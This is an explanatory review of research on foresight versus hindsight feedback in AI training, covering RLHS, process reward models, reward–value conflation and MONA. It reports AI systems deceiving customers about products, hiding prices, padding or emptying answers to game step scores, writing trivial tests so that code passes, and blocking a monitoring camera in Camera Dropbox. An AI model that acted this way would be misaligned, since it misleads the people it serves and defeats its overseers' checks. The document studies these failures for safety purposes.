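Balepur and colleagues add that reward models are better at predicting which plans people prefer than which plans help them. This holds for all six models on trivia, where they matched participants' preferences in 60% to 66% of pairs, but it holds clearly for only two on mathematics. The reward models consistently favoured plans that were worse for the GPT-4o agent, picking the plan it did better with only 35% to 43% of the time.

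The low agreement partly reflects noise in the measure of helpfulness, since people carried out each plan only eight or nine times on average. Suppose one plan leads to a correct answer 75% of the time and the other 65%. After nine attempts at each, the better plan would have the better record only about 68% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with the records only that often. The participants' overall agreement of 54% would then mean that they had identified the better plan about 61% of the time. The records are somewhat more reliable than this because they also include speed.

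Another test in the study doesn't depend on these records. The interface assigned plans at random, so some people received the plan they had chosen and others the plan they had rejected. The two groups rarely differed in accuracy or speed. This also counts against the idea that participants had chosen the plans that suited them. But the test could easily miss a small benefit. In the example above, people who identify the better plan 61% of the time would answer correctly only 2.2 percentage points more often with their preferred plan, which is hard to detect in a few thousand attempts. People's foresight was weak in this study, but it may have been slightly better than chance.

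### Why the forecasts failed

Participants preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. They also favoured mathematics plans with repetitive vocabulary and trivia plans that reused words from the question. Balepur and colleagues describe these as shallow cues, but the cues together explained only 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences, compared with 37% to 58% for the models' preferences. Shorter trivia plans did help people more, but in mathematics none of the measured features predicted which plan would help.

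Some of the failures were impossible to foresee from reading the plans. One trivia question asked about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. One plan was to look for his "major films" and the other was to look for his "biggest box office hit". Participants preferred the second plan, but the search tool returned an unhelpful page for that phrase, and their accuracy was 67% instead of 100%.

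Other mistakes were easier to avoid. In a basketball problem, most people preferred the familiar method of adding up a player's points over the whole season and dividing by the number of games at the end. They were right 30% of the time with this method, while everyone who worked with points per game from the start got the right answer.

The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts by people and the agent to follow the 25 least helpful plans. Most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. One step, for example, was to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by a price, and someone counted six letters instead of seven. A plan can therefore meet a standard of correctness, like those used to judge reasoning steps, and still be hard to follow.

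### When an assistant can influence the forecast

Nobody had a reason to make the plans in Planorama misleading. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study what happens when developers train an assistant on judgements people make before they know the outcome.

 They consider a person who talks to an assistant and then acts on the conversation. The person's utility is the total reward from what follows. Let $z$ be the person's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $EU(s, z)$ the utility the person can expect if they act on $z$ while the world is in state $s$. The foresight value averages over what the person believes about the world:

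$$\overrightarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

The hindsight value averages over a separate model of the world, $P^W$:

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

The assistant's words can change the person's beliefs $b$, so they can raise the foresight value without improving anything. If the model of the world doesn't take the conversation as input, the words don't change $P^W$, and the assistant can raise the hindsight value only by leading the person to act better.

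For example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and no television in the shop has it. On Liang and colleagues' scale, buying an unsuitable television has a utility of −1, leaving without one has a utility of 0, and buying the cheapest suitable one has a utility of 1. If the customer believes with probability $p$ that the cheapest television has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is

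$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

An honest chatbot brings $p$ close to 0, and the customer leaves. A chatbot that falsely claims the television has 8K brings $p$ close to 1, so the customer expects a utility of 1 and gets −1. Training on foresight rewards this lie, which training on hindsight would penalise.

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which Liang and colleagues propose, a language model simulates the purchase and its result before anyone rates the conversation. The hindsight value is therefore also a forecast, but the assistant can't influence it by what it tells the customer. An inaccurate simulation can still help, because its errors don't favour one sales pitch over another.

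### Simulated customers and real ones

In the training experiments, all the feedback came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. The model also simulated the customers, their decisions and the outcomes of those decisions. The table shows the results for a chatbot built on Llama-2-7B and trained with PPO. Both columns use a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Simulated satisfaction | True utility |
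|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a result simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback left its simulated customers almost perfectly satisfied, but much worse off than if they had bought nothing. Simulated hindsight from the small model worked nearly as well as that from the large one, which supports the argument that the simulation needn't be very accurate.

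Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots built on Llama-3-8B with 200 people, each given one shopping task with a set requirement. Half used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used the one trained on simulated hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

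| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the result were almost the same for both chatbots, although one served people far better. But people could judge the service reasonably well in advance if the chatbot told them the truth. For the chatbot trained on hindsight, the average rating hardly changed after the result, and people's early ratings were correlated with their true utility (p = 0.0005). For the other chatbot, the researchers found no significant correlation (p = 0.47).

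Each participant in the experiment received a requirement but not the relevant facts, and then learned whether the purchase met the requirement. This made hindsight unusually informative, because few real decisions have such a clear result so soon.

To check the simulated customers, the researchers showed ten training scenarios to 30 people each. The majority preferred the same shop as the language model in all ten, and the model's actions matched people's 95% of the time. But with only ten scenarios, a model that matched the majority just three quarters of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 18 attempts.

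Hindsight can also leave out what the person most needs to know. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, which gave a utility of 770/950, or about 0.81. Someone who learns only that the racks are adjustable has no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight of this kind may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices.

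Their theory adds a condition about time. If the person sees $N$ steps of the consequences, future rewards are discounted by $\gamma$ per step, and rewards vary within a range of 1, the part they don't see can change a comparison by up to

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50, so a result that arrives early can also mislead. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) raises the same concern about judging advice only once when its consequences take time to appear.

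### Asking about success or about the step

Hindsight can also make a judgement less useful, depending on the question. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had six AI models judge the actions of agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents control with text commands. Most of the detailed results concern JEV, a commercial model that answers questions with a choice or a probability instead of text.

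The judges saw either the steps up to the action in question or the whole run, without a label for success. Liu and colleagues asked them either how likely the agent was to complete the task if it took this action and then continued as usual (the success question), or whether the action had made a useful contribution to the goal (the contribution question).

A good judge should score an action that achieves a subgoal, such as heating a mug, above one that changes nothing, such as looking around again. JEV's average scores across 462 runs, with the whole run visible, were as follows.

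| Type of action | Success question | Contribution question |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved a subgoal | 0.632 | 0.659 |
| Other | 0.604 | 0.440 |
| Changed nothing | 0.577 | 0.298 |

On the contribution question, actions that achieved a subgoal scored 0.36 higher than actions in the same run that changed nothing. The gap was only 0.05 on the success question. All six models had a larger gap on the contribution question.

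The reason is that a forecast of success can differ between steps only while the result is uncertain. Let $R$ be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let $\tau$ be the whole run. A judge who sees the steps so far estimates $P(R = 1 \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t)$, which can rise after a good action and fall after a bad one. A judge who sees everything and works out the result knows that

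$$P(R = 1 \mid \tau) = R$$

for every step. The useful actions and the pointless ones then get the same score. Whether an action contributed can still differ from one step to the next, and later events help to show it.

In one run, an agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug there cold, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back. Given only the steps so far, JEV gave the premature placement a contribution score of 0.79 and opening the microwave a score of 0.20. Given the whole run, it scored them 0.60 and 0.76.

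The success question required the models to estimate what would probably happen if the same agent continued from that point, not whether the run had succeeded. A careful judge could imagine continuations other than the real one, but the nearly uniform scores suggest that the models relied on the real one.

Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train an agent with 1.5 billion parameters. They added the scores to the advantages that GRPO computes from the final result:

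$$A_{i,t} = A_{i,t}^{\text{out}} + 0.5\,(s_{i,t} - \bar{s})$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is the score of step $t$ in run $i$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score over all runs at the same task. With the contribution scores, opening the microwave in the mug run has an advantage 0.27 higher than a repeated look around the room, which scored 0.23. If every step of a run has the same score, the extra term mostly repeats the final result.

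The table shows the trained agents' success rates in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| What JEV saw | Question | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores from JEV | None | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Steps so far | Success | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Steps so far | Contribution | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole run | Success | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole run | Contribution | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Hindsight made the contribution scores a better training signal in both environments. It made the success scores much worse in ALFWorld and hardly changed them in WebShop. JEV completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions, so it was far better at recognising useful actions afterwards than at choosing them.

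The figures in the first row come from an earlier study by other researchers, so comparisons between the other rows are more reliable. Even in those rows, the reported margins don't cover differences between training runs, although Liu and colleagues repeated the evaluation of each agent with different random seeds.

### Outcome bias

People also let results influence judgements that should not depend on them. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated this decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

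The students knew the risk in both cases, and the researchers asked them to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, ratings were 0.70 higher after a success. This effect is called outcome bias, in which the result changes the rating of a decision even though it gives no new information about how good the decision was.

The effect is well established. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of the case. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure, and still 0.64 higher among people who said that the outcome shouldn't count. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, found average ratings of 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death,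 even though the operation that ended in death was the better decision because its risk was 2% instead of 8%.

AI judges have a similar weakness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a known bias, in which a judge overlooks errors in the reasoning when the final result is correct. Liu and colleagues' contribution question includes a warning against this kind of mistake: "Later failure does not erase earlier useful progress." They don't report how the judges would have scored the actions without the warning.

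Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be legitimate evidence if the decision-maker knew something that the judge didn't, so changing a judgement after the result isn't always a bias. In the shopping study, the chatbot had the product details, so a customer who discovers that the television lacks 8K has learned that the chatbot misled them and should lower the rating.

The Andrew Stanton plan is different because its author couldn't have known how the search tool would respond. Its failure isn't evidence of poor thinking, but it is a good reason not to use the plan again with the same tool. Judging the plan in hindsight is therefore biased if we are judging its author, but not if we are choosing a plan for the next person.

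In training, a single result is a poor label for a single decision, but an average over many results can be a good estimate of value. The average of many endings of the half-written report, for example, comes close to the report's value, though no single ending reveals it. Luck distorts the estimate most when developers have only a few results for each kind of decision. If an action leads to disaster 2% of the time, there is an 82% chance that ten results will include no disaster, but someone who knows the risk can take it into account beforehand.

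Hindsight also leaves out what the decision-maker expected. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) points out that common training methods for agents use only information from after the action, so the update is the same whether the agent expected success or failure.

Outcome bias can also affect judgements made before the outcome. Lewis and Simmons (2019) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. They suggest that people apply outcome bias in advance, so effort seems more worthwhile when success is likely.

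### Whether foresight preferences are real preferences

Participants in the study by Balepur and colleagues had to predict which plan would make them faster and more accurate. Those who chose wrongly were mistaken about how to reach a goal, which doesn't mean they were wrong about the goal. Their errors therefore don't show that what people prefer beforehand isn't what they really want. Balepur and colleagues come close to that conclusion when they contrast plans that look helpful with plans that help.

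A customer who wants 8K resolution but buys the wrong television by mistake still wants 8K resolution afterwards. Only their belief about the television has changed. In the bootstrapped return model, this kind of mistake is an error in the person's estimate of the future, not part of the reward. A developer would therefore be wrong to infer from the purchase that the customer prefers low resolution.

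People may also prefer a plan for reasons that speed and accuracy don't measure, such as enjoying it more, learning more from it, or finding it less tiring. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) cites evidence that users like quick replies and little effort, even though some extra effort might improve their results. A person who knowingly accepts a slightly worse result for an easier time hasn't made a mistake. Balepur and colleagues warn that training only for measured helpfulness could become paternalistic.

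*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses the answers users choose to estimate how much they care about accuracy. If a user with average tastes is shown two otherwise similar answers, one with a perfect accuracy score and one scored 7 out of 10, and doesn't reject both, they pick the more accurate one only 57% of the time. An estimated 16% of users give accuracy no weight, and users differ widely in how much they like links, emoji and tables.

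These figures don't prove that 16% of people are indifferent to the truth. The choices are foresight judgements too, and someone who can't tell which answer is accurate will choose the same way as someone who doesn't care. To separate the two, researchers could tell users the accuracy scores and let them choose again.

This objection has less force against Planorama. The question there was explicitly about accuracy and speed, and the 12 participants who did best on those measures each received an extra $50. Other wishes may have influenced some choices, but they can't make a wrong prediction correct. The objection matters more when developers apply the result to requests where nobody has specified the goal.

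Emotional support is one such area. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), people rated a chatbot's replies about equally helpful whether it replied in its default style (2.73), as a friend (2.87) or as a therapist (2.78), although the replies differed substantially in how they responded to the user's views. The raters may have missed the differences, or noticed them and not minded. Later outcomes could help show which is true, but only if people agree on what good support should achieve.

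Developers therefore have reason to collect both kinds of judgement. Foresight judgements are quick and can include risks that haven't yet caused harm, and MONA deliberately withholds outcomes from the overseer. Hindsight judgements can expose false claims and plans that are hard to follow. If the two disagree, it helps to ask what the person has learned in between. There is reason to trust the later judgement if they learned new facts about the television, but not if they only saw bad luck in an operation with a known risk.

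Sometimes the two judgements disagree because the person's priorities have changed, not because of facts or luck. Someone might choose an easy plan because they want to finish quickly, then work through a harder one and be glad of what they learned. They may have correctly predicted both the effort and what they would learn, but come to care more about learning. Both preferences are real, and a better forecast wouldn't show which one an assistant should follow.

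## What happens when intermediate scores are optimised

Even an accurate forecast can do harm if training uses it badly. Suppose a reader correctly estimates the expected final score of an unfinished report after every paragraph. Developers could reward the writer with the sum of these estimates, but the writer may then get the most reward by never finishing. They could instead reward only the change from one estimate to the next, or train the writer to choose whichever next paragraph leads to the highest estimate, without counting anything that comes later.

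### When the means pay like the goal

Marklund and colleagues analyse the case where the payments add up. In their definition, a reward function $\hat{r}$ conflates reward and value if

$$c\,\hat{r}(s) + k = (1 - \beta)\, r(s) + \beta\, V^*(s)$$

for some positive $c$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ greater than 0 and at most 1. Here $r$ is the true reward, $V^*$ is the optimal value and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. The tasks in this analysis never end, so a policy's performance is its average reward per step, and value is the total by which future rewards exceed the best possible average. The scale $c$ and the constant $k$ don't affect which policy is best.

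The example has three states: common, means and goal. In the common state, the agent gets no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. If it succeeds, it moves to the means state, where it gets a reward of $-1$ per step. From there it can stay or move to the goal state, which gives a reward of $M$. From the goal state it returns to the common state.

Take $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the means and one at the goal, so it earns

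$$\frac{100 \times 0 - 1 + 20}{102} \approx 0.19$$

per step. No policy does better. The worst policy is to stay in the means, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose developers mistakenly assign a reward of +1 to the means and get everything else right. The full cycle gives 21/102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the means gives 1. An agent that maximises the assigned reward stays there permanently and receives a true reward of −1. Any reward for the means above about 0.2, just 1% of the reward for the goal, has this effect.

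A little conflation is enough to produce such a payment. The table sets the value of the common state to zero.

| State | True reward | Optimal value | 90% reward, 10% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The means have nearly the same value as the goal because they lead straight to it. Mixing in 10% of that value changes a reward of −1 to +0.96, and with these numbers just over 6% would be enough to trap the agent.

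Theorem 1 generalises the example. However small the degree of conflation, an agent that maximises $\hat{r}$ earns −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. The proof requires $M$ to exceed $9/\beta^2$, which is 900 when $\beta = 0.1$, but the calculation above shows that the failure can occur at much smaller values of $M$.

Theorem 2 shows how developers could end up with such a reward function. Suppose people look ahead and compare fragments by bootstrapped return, while the learning algorithm assumes partial return. Each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, so the reward for that state cancels and people's choices depend only on the values of the states the moves lead to. The algorithm has no term for value, so it learns these values as rewards. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function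 plus a constant, which is complete conflation.

Theorem 3 applies this learned reward to the three-state example. The agent earns −1 whenever

$$M > \frac{1 + \epsilon + \epsilon^2}{1 - \epsilon^2}$$

which is about 1.01 for $\epsilon = 0.01$. The goal is worth pursuing only if $M$ exceeds 1, so the agent fails in almost every case where it had something to gain. With longer fragments, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone, but Theorem 1 suggests that a mixture can be just as harmful.

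An environment is vulnerable when the agent can't return often to the states with high rewards and can remain in, or keep returning to, states that have high value but give less reward than average. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy identify both features in the arcade game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the function rewarded it for being close to the key and it could collect that reward indefinitely.

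Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 covers only their three-state example and that learned rewards in real settings are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The arcade case supports the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

### The same forecast used in three ways

In the three-state example, the optimal value is a perfect forecast, and its effect depends entirely on how training uses it.

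| Use of the forecast | If the agent stays in the means | If the agent moves on | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added up as reward | Receives 18.6 per step | Receives 0.38 per step on average | −1 |
| Added to the true reward as differences | Receives −1 per step | Receives 0.19 per step on average | 0.19 |
| Maximised one step at a time | Next state has a value of 18.6 | Next state has a value of 19.8 | 0.19 |

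When the agent is rewarded for changes in the forecast, it gains 18.6 on entering the means and 1.2 on reaching the goal, then loses 19.8 on returning to the common state. These amounts sum to zero over the cycle, as in potential-based shaping. Staying in the means doesn't change the forecast, so the agent receives only the true reward of −1.

An agent that maximises the forecast one step at a time also moves on from the means, because the goal has a higher value. But it relies more on the forecast being accurate. If the forecast overrated the means by more than 1.2, this agent would stay there for ever. Differences in the forecast would still cancel, because shaping works with any potential.

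### Tasks that end

A language model's answer must eventually end, but the model's own output usually determines when, and it can collect intermediate scores for many steps before it reaches the length limit.

Suppose developers reward the writer of the half-written report with the current forecast after each paragraph. Finishing in three good paragraphs, with forecasts of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, would score 2.4 in total. Adding 20 paragraphs of padding that leave the forecast at 0.44 would score 8.8. If developers rewarded changes in the forecast instead, finishing would score 0.56 and padding would score nothing.

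Part of the problem in Montezuma's Revenge is that the agent would lose all further rewards by completing the level. A deadline limits how much an agent can gain by stalling, but the agent may still do better by stalling until the deadline than by finishing early.

If every answer had the same number of steps, padding could not raise the sum of the forecasts, but a worse answer could still have the higher sum. An answer that looked promising and turned out badly, with forecasts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, would total 2.0. One that started at 0.3 and rose to 0.5 and then 1.0 would total only 1.8.

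A model can raise its total score by writing more steps if most steps score above zero, or fewer if most score below zero. Training experiments have produced both long, padded answers and nearly empty ones.

### Summed step scores in language-model training

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested summed scores directly. They trained a process reward model on the human step labels in PRM800K, then used it to train language models on about 8,000 competition problems, with eight attempts at each problem in every round. The scores are judgements of correctness, so the experiment tests the effect of summing scores but doesn't specifically test forecasts of success.

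The standard method raises or lowers the probability of a step according to the sum of that step's score and all later scores. The table shows one solution from the paper's training, with no baseline subtracted. The last column uses the paper's alternative method, which gives more weight to the lowest scores.

| Step | Part of the solution | Score | Sum from this step on | Reweighted sum from this step on |
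|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Although the solution is wrong, ordinary summing makes its three thinking steps more likely and all its solving steps less likely. A model trained this way learns to discuss the problem without solving it. The reweighted sums make every step less likely, with the largest reduction at step 5, where the first error occurs.

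In its pure form, the alternative scores a solution by its worst step, $w$. Each step up to $w$ receives

$$G_t = \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n)$$

and each later step receives zero. Adding another good step can't raise the minimum, so padding no longer pays.

The main results are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, averaged over five sets of problems.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
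|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Step scores, summed | About 30% after 80 training steps |
| Correctness of the final answer | 48.3% |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% |
| Step scores, minimum, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

With summed scores, performance collapsed after 25 training steps, even when training also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems. The differences among the successful methods are less certain. The five results listed for the method that used the minimum score without rewarding correct answers average 48.3%, not the reported 49.3%. The combined method leads almost entirely because of one small contest, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60%.

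Taking the minimum of the step scores delayed reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers don't want, but didn't prevent it. When Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone, the model eventually began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. In the main run this happened after 270 training steps. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its high scores for these replies didn't reflect the lack of a solution afterwards. A reply with no mathematical steps also has no bad step to lower its minimum score.

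They recommended providing correct answers for a tenth of the problems as a remedy, but this worked less well in a later test. Gadetsky and colleagues used the minimum with two process reward models, one trained with step labels and one without. Training with the first led to reward hacking in every language model they tried, even when they added rewards for correct answers on 10% of the data. With the second, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write a single correct step and stop. Adding the rewards for correct answers didn't reliably improve the final results or delay the hacking.

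### Averages and scores for single turns

Dividing by the number of steps might seem to solve the problem with sums. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried this with a model that marks each step correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict $y$ of 1 or 0 on the whole solution. If $k$ of $n$ steps are correct, the reward is

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

The language model learned to break simple operations into many small steps. A solution with nine correct steps and one wrong one has a step average of 0.90. If the model splits each correct step in two, the average rises to 18/19, or about 0.95, although the mathematics is no better. Averaging performed worst of the four ways of using the scores that were compared.

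Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps and then added the rewards up. The model responded by putting its entire solution into one step, because a single correct step received the full reward of 1 while a step in a longer solution received only a fraction. The best results came from rewarding a step only if both the step and the whole solution were judged correct, and penalising it only if both were judged wrong. This method averaged 44.0% on three tests, compared with 41.1% when training used only the verdict on the whole solution. But without a penalty for extra steps, it also encouraged the model to write more of them.

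The same pattern can appear when the scored units aren't reasoning steps. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to write critiques and rewards it when they resemble human critiques. After long training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. This continued until the researchers told the similarity-scoring model to check for repetition.

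An agent can also waste steps when training doesn't add its scores up. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. An AI judge scored each turn, and a different AI model helped to grade the finished work. The advantage of turn $t$ in attempt $i$ was

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

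where the outcome term compares the finished result with other attempts at the same task, and the process term compares the turn's score with scores for the same turn number in those attempts. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. In one version, the researchers reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30 of the 50 training updates.

| Training | Overall score | Score on the longest tasks | Runs cut off before finishing | Tool calls per run |
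|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 61.4 |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 52.2 |
| Outcome and turn scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 165.8 |
| Outcome and turn scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 99.5 |

With the fixed weight, the turn scores kept rising late in training while the outcomes got worse. The agent kept inspecting footage and gathering evidence, and often ran out of budget before delivering anything. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge encouraged useful habits that the agent then overused. Inspecting more footage can seem sensible at every turn, even when the agent should have finished long ago.

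Turn scores were still useful early in training, especially on the longest tasks, where even the fixed weight improved on outcome-only training. The researchers evaluated each trained agent four times, which reduces evaluation noise but doesn't measure how much the results would vary across training runs.

### Maximising approval one step at a time

A hack can also consist of several steps that each look harmless. An agent might first disable a check and later exploit its absence. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the incentive for such plans. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer, which can be a person or a model, estimates how useful each action will be for the rest of the task. The agent then chooses the action that maximises

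$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards from all later steps. MONA never passes a later reward back to an earlier action, so an agent gains nothing by preparing a future hack unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

The agent can still act with foresight, but that foresight comes from the overseer. In the example of the half-written report, an overseer who forecasts a score of 0.68 if the writer checks the figures and 0.36 otherwise would train the writer to check them. If the writer's behaviour after that step stayed the same, the report's expected score would rise from 0.44 to 0.68.

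Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the approval equals the expected future reward when an expert takes over after the action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. If the approval equals the optimal value of the next state, the agent's policy is optimal, as in the three-state example. Both results assume perfect optimisation and a true reward that correctly expresses the goal.

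### Writing tests and blocking a camera

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code was mainly the share of those tests the code passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

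Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned whatever list it received. Later in training, it often repeated one test and wrote code that returned a constant. These programs earned high rewards but did badly on separate, thorough tests.

MONA used the same rewards, except that the reward for the code no longer affected how the model learned to write tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, and this held over ten training runs of each method. Training didn't encourage the model to write easy tests, because passing them later didn't improve the score for writing them. This meant the judge didn't have to recognise when tests were too easy.

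Camera Dropbox is a simpler environment that allows longer plans. An agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It receives a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. The second box adds 1 to the reward, so the hack earns more than the intended behaviour even if it takes many extra steps.

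With a long planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera. With MONA and accurate approval, it pushed in a single box as intended. In a further test, the agent started out always blocking the camera, and training with MONA made it stop. This suggests that MONA changes which behaviour is rewarded, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the hack.

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from the value function of a policy that already did the task as intended. To simulate a less reliable overseer, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to these values. With more noise, the agent that looked only one step ahead failed more often. Letting it plan over a few more steps restored performance, and even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough to solve the task but too short for the hack. Developers of a real system wouldn't know in advance which horizons these were.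 With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval.

### Why the overseer mustn't see the outcome

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another experiment, a frozen model finished the task after the agent's action, and the result was used as approval. The agent still optimised only one step, but multi-step reward hacking returned because the agent learned to choose actions that led the frozen model to complete the hack. When approval is based on results, the agent is rewarded for any plan that produces them, including one the overseer would reject if they understood it.

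They therefore recommend that the overseer predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues, without observing what happens. The overseer can consult experts, or even a prediction market, but traders who notice a hack might correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the result is undesirable.

This advice conflicts with the findings of Liang and colleagues, whose shopping chatbot served people better when training used simulated outcomes. The two methods address different dangers. Hindsight exposes a lie told within a single conversation. MONA does not solve that problem, since an agent can still gain approval by making a bad action look good. But hindsight can reward an agent for a long plan that tampers with the evidence to make the result look good. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep approval independent of outcomes and to use other methods against deception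 within one step.

### The price of MONA

An agent trained with MONA will generally earn less measured reward than one trained ordinarily, and some of the lost reward may reflect good performance. MONA discourages good strategies that people don't understand as well as harmful ones. In a 2016 match, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance.

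MONA also offers no protection against a hack that fits within a single step. In the programming experiment, for example, the model could still have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Developers therefore need steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Even then, an agent might use a multi-step hack that it found by accident or learned elsewhere. Because of these drawbacks, the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

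Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined whether the method works when the overseer's forecasts are learned. The comparison starts from the original PPO results:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

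The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released, so they confirm the published contrast but aren't an independent replication. For the last row, Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval.

The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it rarely did the task either. It seldom got even one box into the hole, so it had little opportunity to push in two. It had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the new results come from single runs. Heath acknowledges that longer training could improve the agent's performance or bring the hacking back.

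The learned approval also relied on someone identifying examples of hacking, which are needed to train a classifier that predicts it. That is easy in Camera Dropbox, where the designers know about the blocked camera, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise the hack.
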